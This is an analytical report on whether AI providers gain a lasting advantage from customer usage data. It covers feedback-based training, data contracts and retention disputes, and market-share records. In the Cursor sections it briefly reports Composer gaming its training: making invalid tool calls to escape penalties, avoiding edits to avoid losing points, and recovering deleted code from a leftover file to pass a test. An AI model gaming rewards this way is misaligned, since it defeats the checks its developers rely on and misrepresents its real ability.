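Programmers have a strong reason to correct a model's mistakes, because their code has to work. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used these corrections to improve CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that suggests code at the cursor. Their system records the text on either side of the cursor when the assistant makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes whatever code is now between those two pieces of text as the right answer. Another AI model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters remove errors, passwords and personal information. The team then fine-tunes the assistant to produce that code in the same situation. Because the training uses the finished code, the assistant can learn from a programmer who ignored the suggestion and typed something else.

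Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% of the old model's. The outside result is good evidence of across-user learning, because a model trained on feedback from programmers at one company then helped people elsewhere. The share of code that the assistant wrote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3% at Tencent Cloud.

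Dong and colleagues argue that such data gives the leading product a "strategic moat", because a better assistant attracts more users and more corrections. Their main result gives little support to this, because they used a fixed set of 50,000 examples and attribute the improvement to better ways of extracting, filtering and mixing them. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users who each made about 273 requests, or about 2.7 million requests a day. A rival with a hundredth as many users would receive 50,000 requests in about two days, although it would have to discard some of them.

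A separate test supports the moat argument better. When the team increased the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000, the model's suggestions resembled the correct code more closely, and the improvement showed no clear sign of levelling off. That range is too narrow to show whether a company with a hundred times more data would keep an advantage.

### Cursor's loop

The clearest case of a working feedback loop comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day when Cursor released a new version in September 2025. Cursor could release an updated model to users and collect the data for the next update in one and a half to two hours.

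Their simplified example gives the model a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the suggestion has at least a 25% chance of success. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance.

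The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The model had mainly learned from the usage data when not to interrupt programmers with a suggestion.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs its tests on the new version and releases it. In a comparison among users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

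Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. Cursor at first threw out attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

This way of learning depends on having many users now. Jackson and colleagues found that the signal was noisy and required large batches of data, and that data from the current version of the model worked best. A small rival would struggle to collect enough data to update its model every few hours. But a leader's old data would also be less useful than in Hagiu and Wright's theory, where a firm keeps everything it has learned. A rival that won many users would soon have fresh data.

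Cursor could run this loop because it owned the program where people accepted, changed or deleted code. A provider that only supplied a model through an API might see the request but not what users did with the answer. The loop therefore helped Cursor, an application company, depend less on the providers whose models it also sold. Providers can get similar data by running their own tools, as OpenAI does with Codex.

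Even Cursor did not rely on usage data alone. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor then trained it further on code and applied reinforcement learning in a simulation of its own software. Jackson and colleagues describe such simulations as the main way to train coding models, but they write that these simulations are limited because a computer is much easier to imitate than the person using it.

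### Expert judgement that stayed with the customer

In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater reported that it had improved a model with its own experts' judgement. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* covers six routine tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. Bridgewater's investors find these tasks easy but have trouble explaining how they do them. For example, they judged an article about President Trump's claims on Greenland irrelevant to US markets, but one about new tariffs on China relevant.

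Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with the investors only about half the time when the prompt simply stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions. They noticed, for example, that a small company's stock market debut is financially relevant but uninteresting to a fund that studies whole economies, so they added a category for such news. Better prompts raised accuracy to the mid-70s. The best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as OpenAI's GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%. Investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

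Bridgewater next trained an open-weight Qwen model. It first bought labels from non-experts, but many of the labels were wrong and the model trained on them performed poorly. To save its experts' time, Bridgewater trained a model on the purchased labels and tested it on the same examples. Where the model disagreed with a label, either the example was hard or the label was wrong, so Bridgewater sent only those cases to its experts.

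The final model agreed with the investors 84.7% of the time. On 1,000 documents, it would make 153 mistakes, compared with 218 for the best commercial model. It cost about one-fourteenth as much to run, though this figure excludes the cost of the experts and the training.

The study shows that expert corrections are valuable, because the leading models had not learned this judgement from public text and even the experts' best instructions did not convey all of it. It also shows that a customer can keep that value, since Bridgewater used the labels to train its own model and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received none of them. If Bridgewater had let a provider train a shared model on the labels, competing funds could have bought access to that model.

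The result depended on the training method as well as the labels. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, another version of the same account, reports the intermediate scores. The Qwen model began at 44.8%, and a standard form of reinforcement learning raised it to 73.5%, still below GPT 5.5 with a good prompt. Changes to the training method added the other 11 points. A customer therefore needs engineers who can try several methods, much as firms in Cohen and Levinthal's theory need their own research. Bridgewater also relied on Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the training service Bridgewater used and so benefits from the result. A firm that keeps its knowledge from the leading providers may have to trust another supplier with it.

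The comparison also doesn't include a provider's own leading model trained on the same labels. That model might have done better, and a bank or fund that cared only about accuracy might then accept the risk. The tasks were also narrow, and answers counted as correct when they matched the judgment of Bridgewater's investors. A fund with a different strategy might disagree with many of the labels, which would then be of little use to a provider that wanted to improve its model for everyone.

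Thomson Reuters argues more broadly in a technical report that many institutions could match leading models by continuing to train open-weight ones. If firms with rare expertise do this, providers will lose some of the corrections they would have learned most from.

### Substitutes for usage data

A provider's advantage depends on what its rivals can use in place of its customers' data. The table compares the main options.

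| Training material | What it teaches best | Main weakness | Can a rival get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | Tone and obvious failures | Encourages flattery | Only if it has users |
| Users' edits and finished work | How people do real tasks, including unusual ones | Noisy, and many business contracts exclude it | Only from its own users or a public dataset |
| Paid experts' work | Professional judgement | Expensive, and covers fewer situations | Yes, if it can pay |
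| Synthetic tasks | Skills that need a lot of practice | May differ from real work or contain loopholes | Yes, with engineers and computing power |
| Automatically checked problems | Mathematics and programming | Many kinds of work have no reliable check | Yes |

Providers can use much less expert time by training software to imitate the experts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had one model write short stories and another plan experiments in AI safety. Like writing a credit memo, these tasks have no single right answer. An expert reviews some of the work, and a cheaper model learns to write similar reviews and grades the rest. When the grader's scores stop being reliable, the expert reviews new work to retrain it.

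This matched the results of having the expert grade everything, with a tenth as many expert reviews for the experiment plans and a third as many for the stories. Graders that saw the expert's scores but not the written reasons were much easier to fool. The analyst's explanation of her edit may therefore be worth much more to a provider than a rating.

Direct grading had used up to roughly 100,000 reviews, so a tenth would be about 10,000. At 15 minutes each, these would take one expert 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of work. Any large provider could pay for that much work in many professions. But Ye and Benton used stronger AI models in place of human experts, and people may be less consistent or harder to imitate than those models.

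Synthetic tasks remove most of the human work when software can check the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks to train this model as it did for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it. The program's existing tests show whether it succeeded. Composer sometimes cheated here as well, in one case by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover file.

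*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that after this training, Composer 2.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of coding tests when those models used their lower reasoning settings. The result suggests that a company can get close to the leading providers in programming without those providers' usage data, though Cursor had plenty of its own.

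Automatic checks are only reliable if the answers they check against are correct. Some researchers had reported that models could learn from entirely wrong answers to mathematics problems. In a separate study, Bridgewater found that some of these supposedly wrong answers were correct, and that training on truly wrong answers made models significantly worse. Credit analysis has no such quick check, and even a provider that invented thousands of borrowers would have trouble reproducing the strange cases that real banks encounter.

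### What no public experiment has tested

Nobody has published an experiment that removed all customer data from the training of a leading model. A provider would have to train two models that differed only in whether they used customer data, which would be expensive, and publishing the result would give competitors valuable information.

Even that experiment would not be enough to measure the provider's advantage. Suppose a model scores 80 on professional tasks when trained with customer data and 74 without it, so the data appears to be worth 6 points. If the provider replaced the data with paid experts' work and synthetic tasks and the model scored 79, a rival that could pay for the same substitutes would be only 1 point behind. It would be more useful to train the model on substitutes for the customer data and report how much they cost.

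None of the public studies trains a shared model on corrections from one firm's experts and then tests it on professional work at that firm's competitors, which is the gap that most concerns firms like the bank. Echo comes closest, but its lessons were about code, and much good coding practice is the same everywhere. Bridgewater tested its model only against its own investors' judgement. These studies therefore don't show whether a bank's corrections would teach a model a great deal about lending in general or mostly about that bank.

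Researchers have also tested only half of the data flywheel. Cursor and Tencent measured whether people accepted more of a model's suggestions after training, but not whether the improvement brought in more users. A company could test this by giving the improved model to some randomly chosen firms and the older model to others, then comparing how much work each group sent to the company over the following year.

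## What contracts and retention rules let providers learn

A provider's contracts determine whether it may keep experts' corrections and train on them, and the terms vary with how the customer accesses the model. Different rules would apply to the bank analyst's correction if she made it in a personal account, in the bank's own software, or during a project with the provider's engineers.

### Consumer and business defaults

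The table shows the main arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

| Way of using the model | What the provider stores | Who may read it | May it train models on this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | The user's saved chats | Staff, in limited cases | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Claude, personal plans | Chats, for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not | Staff, in limited cases | Yes, unless the user opts out |
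| OpenAI's API | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days | Staff checking for abuse | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | Nothing after the answer, apart from images that may show child abuse | Only reviewers of those images | Only if the customer opts in |
| Claude's API | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days | Staff, if software flags possible misuse | Only if the customer opts in |
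| Claude Enterprise, the workplace version | Conversations, indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit | Staff, if software flags possible misuse | Only if the customer opts in |
| Claude's Fable and Mythos models, for businesses | Prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, if software flags possible misuse | Only if the customer opts in |

Google and Microsoft also promise business customers that by default they will not train general models on their content. An analyst who pastes a memo into her personal account may therefore give a provider rights that her bank has refused it.

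Business plans also differ in how long the provider keeps data. Anthropic deletes API data within 30 days in most cases, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. It keeps Enterprise data until the customer chooses a shorter period, according to its *Custom Data Retention Controls for Enterprise Plans*.

Providers have changed these defaults in both directions. On March 1, 2023, OpenAI stopped training on API data unless customers opted in (OpenAI, 2023). *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that before Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, it trained on personal users' chats only if they turned a setting on. From September 25, it could do so unless they turned the setting off. Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allow training, and it keeps their feedback on Claude's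 answers for five years too.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to change its promises to businesses on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively. A bank that disliked a change could leave before it took effect, and its earlier prompts would stay under the old terms.

Businesses that join Anthropic's Development Partner Program let it train on whatever they submit, according to its *Service Specific Terms*. A customer could also give away knowledge by accident, because Anthropic may freely use any feedback about its services. If the analyst rejected the draft memo through a feedback form and explained about winter stock, her explanation would probably count as feedback, but the terms are unclear on whether the memo would.

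Customers can also use a model through a cloud company that runs it on its own computers. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic has no access to prompts and outputs, except under special rules for its most capable models. Microsoft likewise keeps its cloud customers' prompts from OpenAI. This protects customers more than a promise not to train on their text, because the model's developer does not receive the text. The developer may still learn how much each customer uses the model. In its terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) gave usage volume as an example of the data it received.

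None of these promises binds a software company that builds on the model. If the bank used a lending application built on Claude, Anthropic's customer would be the application's maker. The bank would have to check the maker's terms to find out whether the maker could train on the analyst's corrections, as Cursor does with its users' work.

### The 2026 dispute over data retention

Zero data retention is the strictest option that providers offer. A provider that stores no data cannot train on it later, even if its terms change. Even with this option, OpenAI may keep encrypted working data from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it. Zero data retention also does not cover several of OpenAI's tools, including those for storing files, fine-tuning models and running a customer's own tests. If a bank kept its questions for judging credit memos in the testing tool, OpenAI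 would hold them until the bank deleted them.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention option for its most capable models, then Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company now keeps business customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds, because some attacks can be seen only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the data. If software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted at the time. Personal plans did not change, since Anthropic already stored those chats.

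Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that the decision would be unpopular and commercially risky, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*. An adviser to companies adopting AI told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that many of those companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton were among the firms that demanded new guarantees or cut their use of leading providers' models.

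In lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a discussion on the Hacker News forum, one commenter noticed that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only "in almost all cases", and pointed out that a coding agent's traffic can contain a company's entire codebase. A regulated firm such as a bank may also have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and arrange audits when it lets another company hold its data, even if it fully trusts that company.

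On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) renewed the company's commitment to zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the data on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software checks for signs of misuse across related requests. If the software finds any, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the problem, while the customer gets the full alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule.

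But OpenAI's commitment also has conditions. After written notice, it may make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers. It would then keep their content in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. Its staff may also read content that its software has flagged if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Anthropic softened its rule on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The Stack noted that the monitoring remains.

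Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that this is temporary and that Anthropic may withdraw it. Storage for at least 30 days was still the default when the company released Fable 5.2 in November. The two providers' plans had nevertheless become much alike, since both let the customer hold the data while the provider's software checks it.

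### What storage for safety allows

A provider that stores a prompt for safety does not gain the right to train on it. Anthropic's supplementary terms let it retain and review data from its most capable models, but its main terms still ban training on that data. Anthropic also promised in June not to use this data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

The storage rule removed a practical barrier to training on customers' prompts. A provider with no copy of a prompt cannot later train on it by mistake or in breach of contract. Once the provider has a copy, the customer depends on the provider's promises and internal controls. Limiting storage to 30 days adds little protection against training, because Cursor's training cycle takes only five hours.

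The wording also leaves some doubt about which safety uses are allowed. If Anthropic used stored prompts to train a small program that recognises attempted hacking, the June promise would seem to permit it, because the program would serve safety and would not be a new Claude model. The main terms would seem to forbid it, because in them Anthropic agrees not to train "models" on customers' content. A bank could ask Anthropic which wording prevails, but the answer would matter little for the bank's knowledge of lending, because a program trained to spot hacking would learn almost nothing about lending.

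### What "no training" leaves open

Anthropic's main terms define a customer's content as what the customer submits to the service and what the service returns. Much of what a provider might learn from a customer falls outside that definition.

**Usage statistics.** OpenAI distinguishes a customer's content from "system data", which it uses to manage and operate its services. System data includes usage statistics, billing information and the "structured output schema", which is the form a customer's software gives the model to fill in. If the bank's form for a credit memo had a field for stock remaining in June, the field's name alone would reveal part of the analyst's rule. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers*, an index of help pages, lists an article on how a system called Clio analyses usage patterns while protecting users' data.

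A provider can delete a prompt and still keep records derived from it. Anthropic's safety software scored conversations, and under a 2024 version of its retention policy, the company kept those scores for seven years, though such scores carry little information about lending.

A provider can learn from a customer's test questions without training on them. For example, it could run two versions of a new model on a bank's questions about credit memos and release the one that scored better. Other banks would then get a better model too. A ban on training does not clearly rule this out.

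The confidentiality clause in Anthropic's terms probably prohibits Anthropic from using a customer's test sets to choose a better general model for other customers. The clause treats customer content as confidential and lets Anthropic use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Choosing a model for other customers is hard to describe as either. For a customer worried about test sets, this clause is therefore more useful than the better-known promise not to train.

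The confidentiality clause is harder to apply to what engineers remember. It doesn't cover information that Anthropic develops independently, without using the customer's. Suppose an engineer learns at one bank that garden centres fill their warehouses before spring, and a year later writes a test question about an invented toy shop that stocks up before Christmas. He might be using the bank's confidential information or common knowledge about retail, and he may not know which.

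The terms also bar customers from using Anthropic's services to build competing products or train competing models, but that clause places no matching limit on Anthropic. If Anthropic sold a lending product, the bank could object to the use of the bank's confidential information but not to the competition itself.

Even a clear breach might cost the provider little in damages. Under the standard terms, neither side can claim lost profits, and each side's liability is limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a bank paid Anthropic $2 million a year and a leak cost it $10 million in lending profits, it could recover at most $2 million, and probably nothing for the lost profits. The bank would also have to go to arbitration, where it would need evidence that only Anthropic could provide. Large banks can negotiate better terms, and a provider caught breaking its promise would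 risk losing many other customers, which may deter it more than the damages.

These documents are good evidence of what a provider has promised and what it is allowed to do, but not of what it does. There is no public evidence that a provider has trained a shared model on business customers' content against its terms, but outsiders would struggle to find such evidence, as OpenAI's changing answers about the Navier–Stokes proof showed. Permission to use data also does not prove that a provider uses it. OpenAI is allowed to train on consumer chats, but that does not reveal how many it selects or how much they help.

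### The "black box absorption" argument

*Black Box Absorption* (Cao, 2025) argues that the danger is how easily an idea can be separated from its wording. Cao calls the useful part an "idea unit", the smallest piece of a new idea that someone else could act on. In the analyst's correction, the idea unit would be the rule that a lender should judge a seasonal business by what it has left after the season. A provider could delete the names of the bank and the borrower, rewrite every sentence and still have the rule.

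Cao traces how an idea might travel from a prompt into a model:

1. The user accepts terms that let the provider use content to improve its services.
2. The provider logs the conversation.
3. Software picks out some conversations for people to review, and may favour unusual or difficult ones because they are useful for training.
4. Reviewers rate or rewrite the model's answers.
5. The provider adds the results to a training set, and the next model generalises from them.

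Other users may then benefit from the idea, and nobody can trace it back to its source. Cao points out that copyright protects how someone expresses an idea but not how the idea works. Trade secret law can protect a method, but the owner would still have to show that someone took it. People may keep using the models anyway, because they would feel the loss of the models immediately, while the loss of an idea is uncertain and distant. Cao proposes that users should be able to see what happened to each idea, decide how a provider may use it, and share in the gains if it improves a product.

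The argument fits personal accounts better than business ones. Cao assumes that users grant a broad licence at the start, but Anthropic's commercial terms disclaim any rights to the customer's content, and the main providers exclude the final step by default for business customers. Cao built the sequence from companies' descriptions of how they handle data and did not trace any particular idea through it. An idea that appears in one conversation among millions may leave no useful trace in a model. Training on WildChat improved models' general behaviour, but the experiments did not test whether the models learned any individual user's insight.

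Cao's account of ideas is more convincing when people do the learning, because an engineer needs only one example to understand the analyst's rule and use it elsewhere.

### Engineers who work inside customers' businesses

Providers have begun sending large numbers of engineers into customers' businesses. Parekh, drawing on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Ode, a firm that Anthropic formed with the investment companies Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 senior engineers and belongs to a $1.5 billion joint venture. The investment firm TPG led a $4 billion investment in a rival OpenAI venture.

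At Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, teams of three Ode engineers are helping to build a service that recognises visitors and reports deliveries. Ode engineers are also mapping how auditors work at two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, so that AI agents can take over parts of their job.

The accounting projects show why customers might worry. A description of how auditors check a company's accounts would give a provider much of what it needs to train an auditing model, and one engineering firm is now producing such descriptions at two competing firms. Consultants also work for competing clients, but they have no shared model to train on what they learn.

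The contracts that settle who owns each project's byproducts are normally private. Ode is a separate firm, so its agreements with both Anthropic and the client matter. The investors' interests may also differ from those of the companies they own. Chamberlain might not want its methods to help another business, but Blackstone could gain if those methods helped another company in its portfolio.

### What one project's byproducts would cost to buy

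Providers already buy similar material. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in January 2026, drew on interviews with 18 people who build or use training tasks for AI models. Each task consists of an instruction and a way to grade the result, and often runs inside an "environment" where the model can practise, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Sellers usually charged $200 to $2,000 per task. A high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. According to SemiAnalysis, copies of ordinary websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds.

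These prices give a rough idea of what a provider would save by keeping a project's byproducts. Suppose its engineers spend several months at the bank and finish with 300 tasks in credit analysis and enough knowledge to copy the bank's lending software. The figure of 300 is a guess, but in one project OpenAI's engineers went through hundreds of real examples with experts from the tractor maker John Deere.

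| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| One copy of the lending software | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $900,000 |
| Total if no other provider may have them (4 to 5 times the price) | $320,000 | $4,500,000 |

The high figures probably exaggerate what the provider would gain. To turn a real example from the bank into a usable task, someone must write a grading method that a model cannot cheat, which takes many attempts, and adjust the difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. If only 100 of the 300 examples became good tasks, the first total would fall to between $40,000 and $500,000. The engineers would still have to build the copy of the bank's software.

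The figures for exclusive sales are especially hard to interpret. If five providers would each buy a task, a seller that promises it to one loses four sales and must charge about five times as much to earn the same. The higher price may therefore reflect the number of potential buyers rather than the value of keeping a task from rivals.

In other respects, market prices may give too low an estimate. They mostly apply to common work, such as updating customer records or filing expense reports, and tasks based on rare credit judgement may have no seller. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it fairly easy to hire experts but hard to manage them and check their work. At the bank, experts check the tasks as part of their jobs because they need the system to work.

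Providers may also be willing to pay more than the usual price for better tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480 each time the provider uses the task, or $2,400 for five uses. The computing would then cost more than most tasks do, so buying a cheap, bad task would waste more money on computing than it saves on the purchase price. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in persuading providers to buy expensive ones.

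The byproducts of many projects would give a provider a useful but not overwhelming advantage. If all of Ode's 160 engineers worked in teams of three and each team finished two projects a year, they would complete about 106 projects annually. At the non-exclusive prices above, the byproducts would cost between $8 million and $95 million to buy. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, so keeping all the byproducts would replace between 1% and 10% of that budget. A rival with enough money could buy much of the same material, and would fall behind mainly in areas where no one was selling it.

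### Companies that refuse to share

Recent reports suggest that providers still lack some of the knowledge they most want. In December 2026, The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from companies in fields such as finance, biotechnology and energy to develop superhuman AI for those fields, but that many of these companies do not trust them with it. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) relays that a large US financial firm, a large utility and a business software company each turned down requests for data, fearing they would help a future competitor. The providers are now looking for ways to obtain expertise without asking firms to hand over their data.

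These requests are evidence against the strongest version of Nadella's and Karp's warning. If ordinary use of the models already gave providers what these companies know, the providers would have less reason to ask for it and risk a refusal. But the requests do not prove that providers learn nothing from use, because a provider could learn a good deal from a company's prompts and still want its records. A bank's records, for example, can cover years of lending decisions and show which borrowers later repaid, while its prompts show only the cases its staff happened to discuss with a model.

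The refusals also show that customers with rare data have bargaining power, though it may not last. Much of what a provider could learn about seasonal businesses from one bank's records is probably in other banks' records too, so the provider may need only a few banks to agree. A struggling bank might sell data that a stronger one would refuse to sell. Once the provider had trained a model on that data, the banks that had refused would lose much of the advantage they were protecting, without being paid for it.

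## Market records: shares, switching, entry and customers that leave

If usage data gave providers a strong data flywheel, the provider with the most users would extend its lead. A rival's new model would win little business, because it would lack years of accumulated corrections. Developers with few customers would stay far behind. Records of spending, usage and prices since 2023 show whether the market has behaved this way.

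### Who leads, and by which count

In September 2026, Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). A year earlier, the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this result. Its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

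Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. These three providers' shares alone give about 2,770 for 2025 and 4,070 for 2026. Concentration therefore rose from the level of a market with between three and four equal firms to that of a market with between two and three.

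Other counts give different results. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, records which of its US customers pay for AI products. On this measure, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May 2026, by 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) reports that OpenAI was catching up by August. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports an August survey in which 33% of 162 firms named OpenAI as their main platform for building AI agents, 24% named Google and 11% named Anthropic. Anthropic can lead in spending without leading in customers because its models cost more and its customers use them heavily. None of these records counts corrections, which would matter most for a flywheel.

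How often the lead has changed also depends on the record. Menlo's earlier reports show one change, from OpenAI, with about half of business spending in 2023, to Anthropic in 2025. The lead changes much more often on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of its traffic at some point in 2025. The ten models with the most traffic in December had about 60% of the total that month, 30% in September and none in February, before their release.

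OpenAI started with far more users than anyone else and still lost its lead in business spending, which is the clearest evidence against a strong flywheel. Anthropic's growing lead since 2025 fits a flywheel better, but a single year of growth also fits many other explanations.

A flywheel might still operate within one kind of work. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's models led in programming through several generations, as one would expect if programmers' corrections improved each new version. But in August 2025 xAI, a newcomer to programming tools, took the lead with a fast, cheap model called Grok Code Fast 1. Any advantage Anthropic had from earlier use was too small to outweigh a low price for many of these developers.

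### Switching, discounts and using several models

A provider can lose market share without losing customers. Taboga (2026) estimated in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their traffic nearly tripled over the same months, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, which gave the four companies more use to learn from. Their share fell because traffic to all other models grew about sixteenfold.

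New models often take customers from older models by the same provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the main rival models hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues conclude that customers saw Anthropic's models as different from its competitors'. This could be because Anthropic had learned something useful from programmers, but differences in style or reliability would have the same effect.

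In Hagiu and Wright's theory, an entrant can overcome a leader's data advantage by selling at a loss until it catches up. How well this works depends on how strongly customers respond to discounts. Providers rarely change the prices of closed models, so Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. They estimated

ln Q = −1.11 × ln(price) + other factors

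where Q is the number of tokens a host processes in a day. A host that charges 10% less therefore processes about 12% more tokens, and its revenue barely changes. When the team compared all models without accounting for their quality, the figure was only −0.55, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

This is a weak response, given that the hosts sell the same model. A new provider would have to give up a lot of revenue to obtain much usage data if customers responded as weakly to its discounts. But the estimate comes from short-term price changes, and a firm may take months to move its software to a cheaper supplier. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, so the estimate partly reflects how that software works.

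On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. If a bank divided its memos this way, the second provider would take at least nine times as long to receive as many memos as the first.

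The Azure records are a poor measure of multihoming, however, since nearly all the widely used models there came from OpenAI, so a firm could use three models and still depend on one provider. Ramp's records are more useful. Its index counts a firm as an AI user if it pays for any AI during the month, and 55.9% of firms did in September 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). If 41% of firms paid Anthropic in May, 39% paid OpenAI and no more than 56% paid any AI provider, then at least 24% paid both, assuming that Begeek's "market shares" are shares of all the firms in Ramp's sample. Paying both providers makes it easier for a firm to move work between them, although the records don't show how it divides the work.

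### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models are the main alternative for a customer that wants to avoid the leading providers. In July 2026, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 a score of 57 on its index of model ability. According to Taboga, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had been about five points behind the best closed model. Anthropic widened the gap again within days by releasing Claude Opus 5, which topped the index, and it has since released Fable 5.2.

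Kimi K3, the open model, was also less than half as fast as Fable 5. Running all of the evaluator's tests still cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, compared with $5,631 with Fable 5.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models had typically caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months. Even so, closed models processed 80% of the tokens in their OpenRouter data, at about six times the price of open models. Some customers chose closed models that cost more and scored worse on standard tests than an open alternative. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand loyalty and distrust of foreign models as possible reasons, but could not separate their effects.

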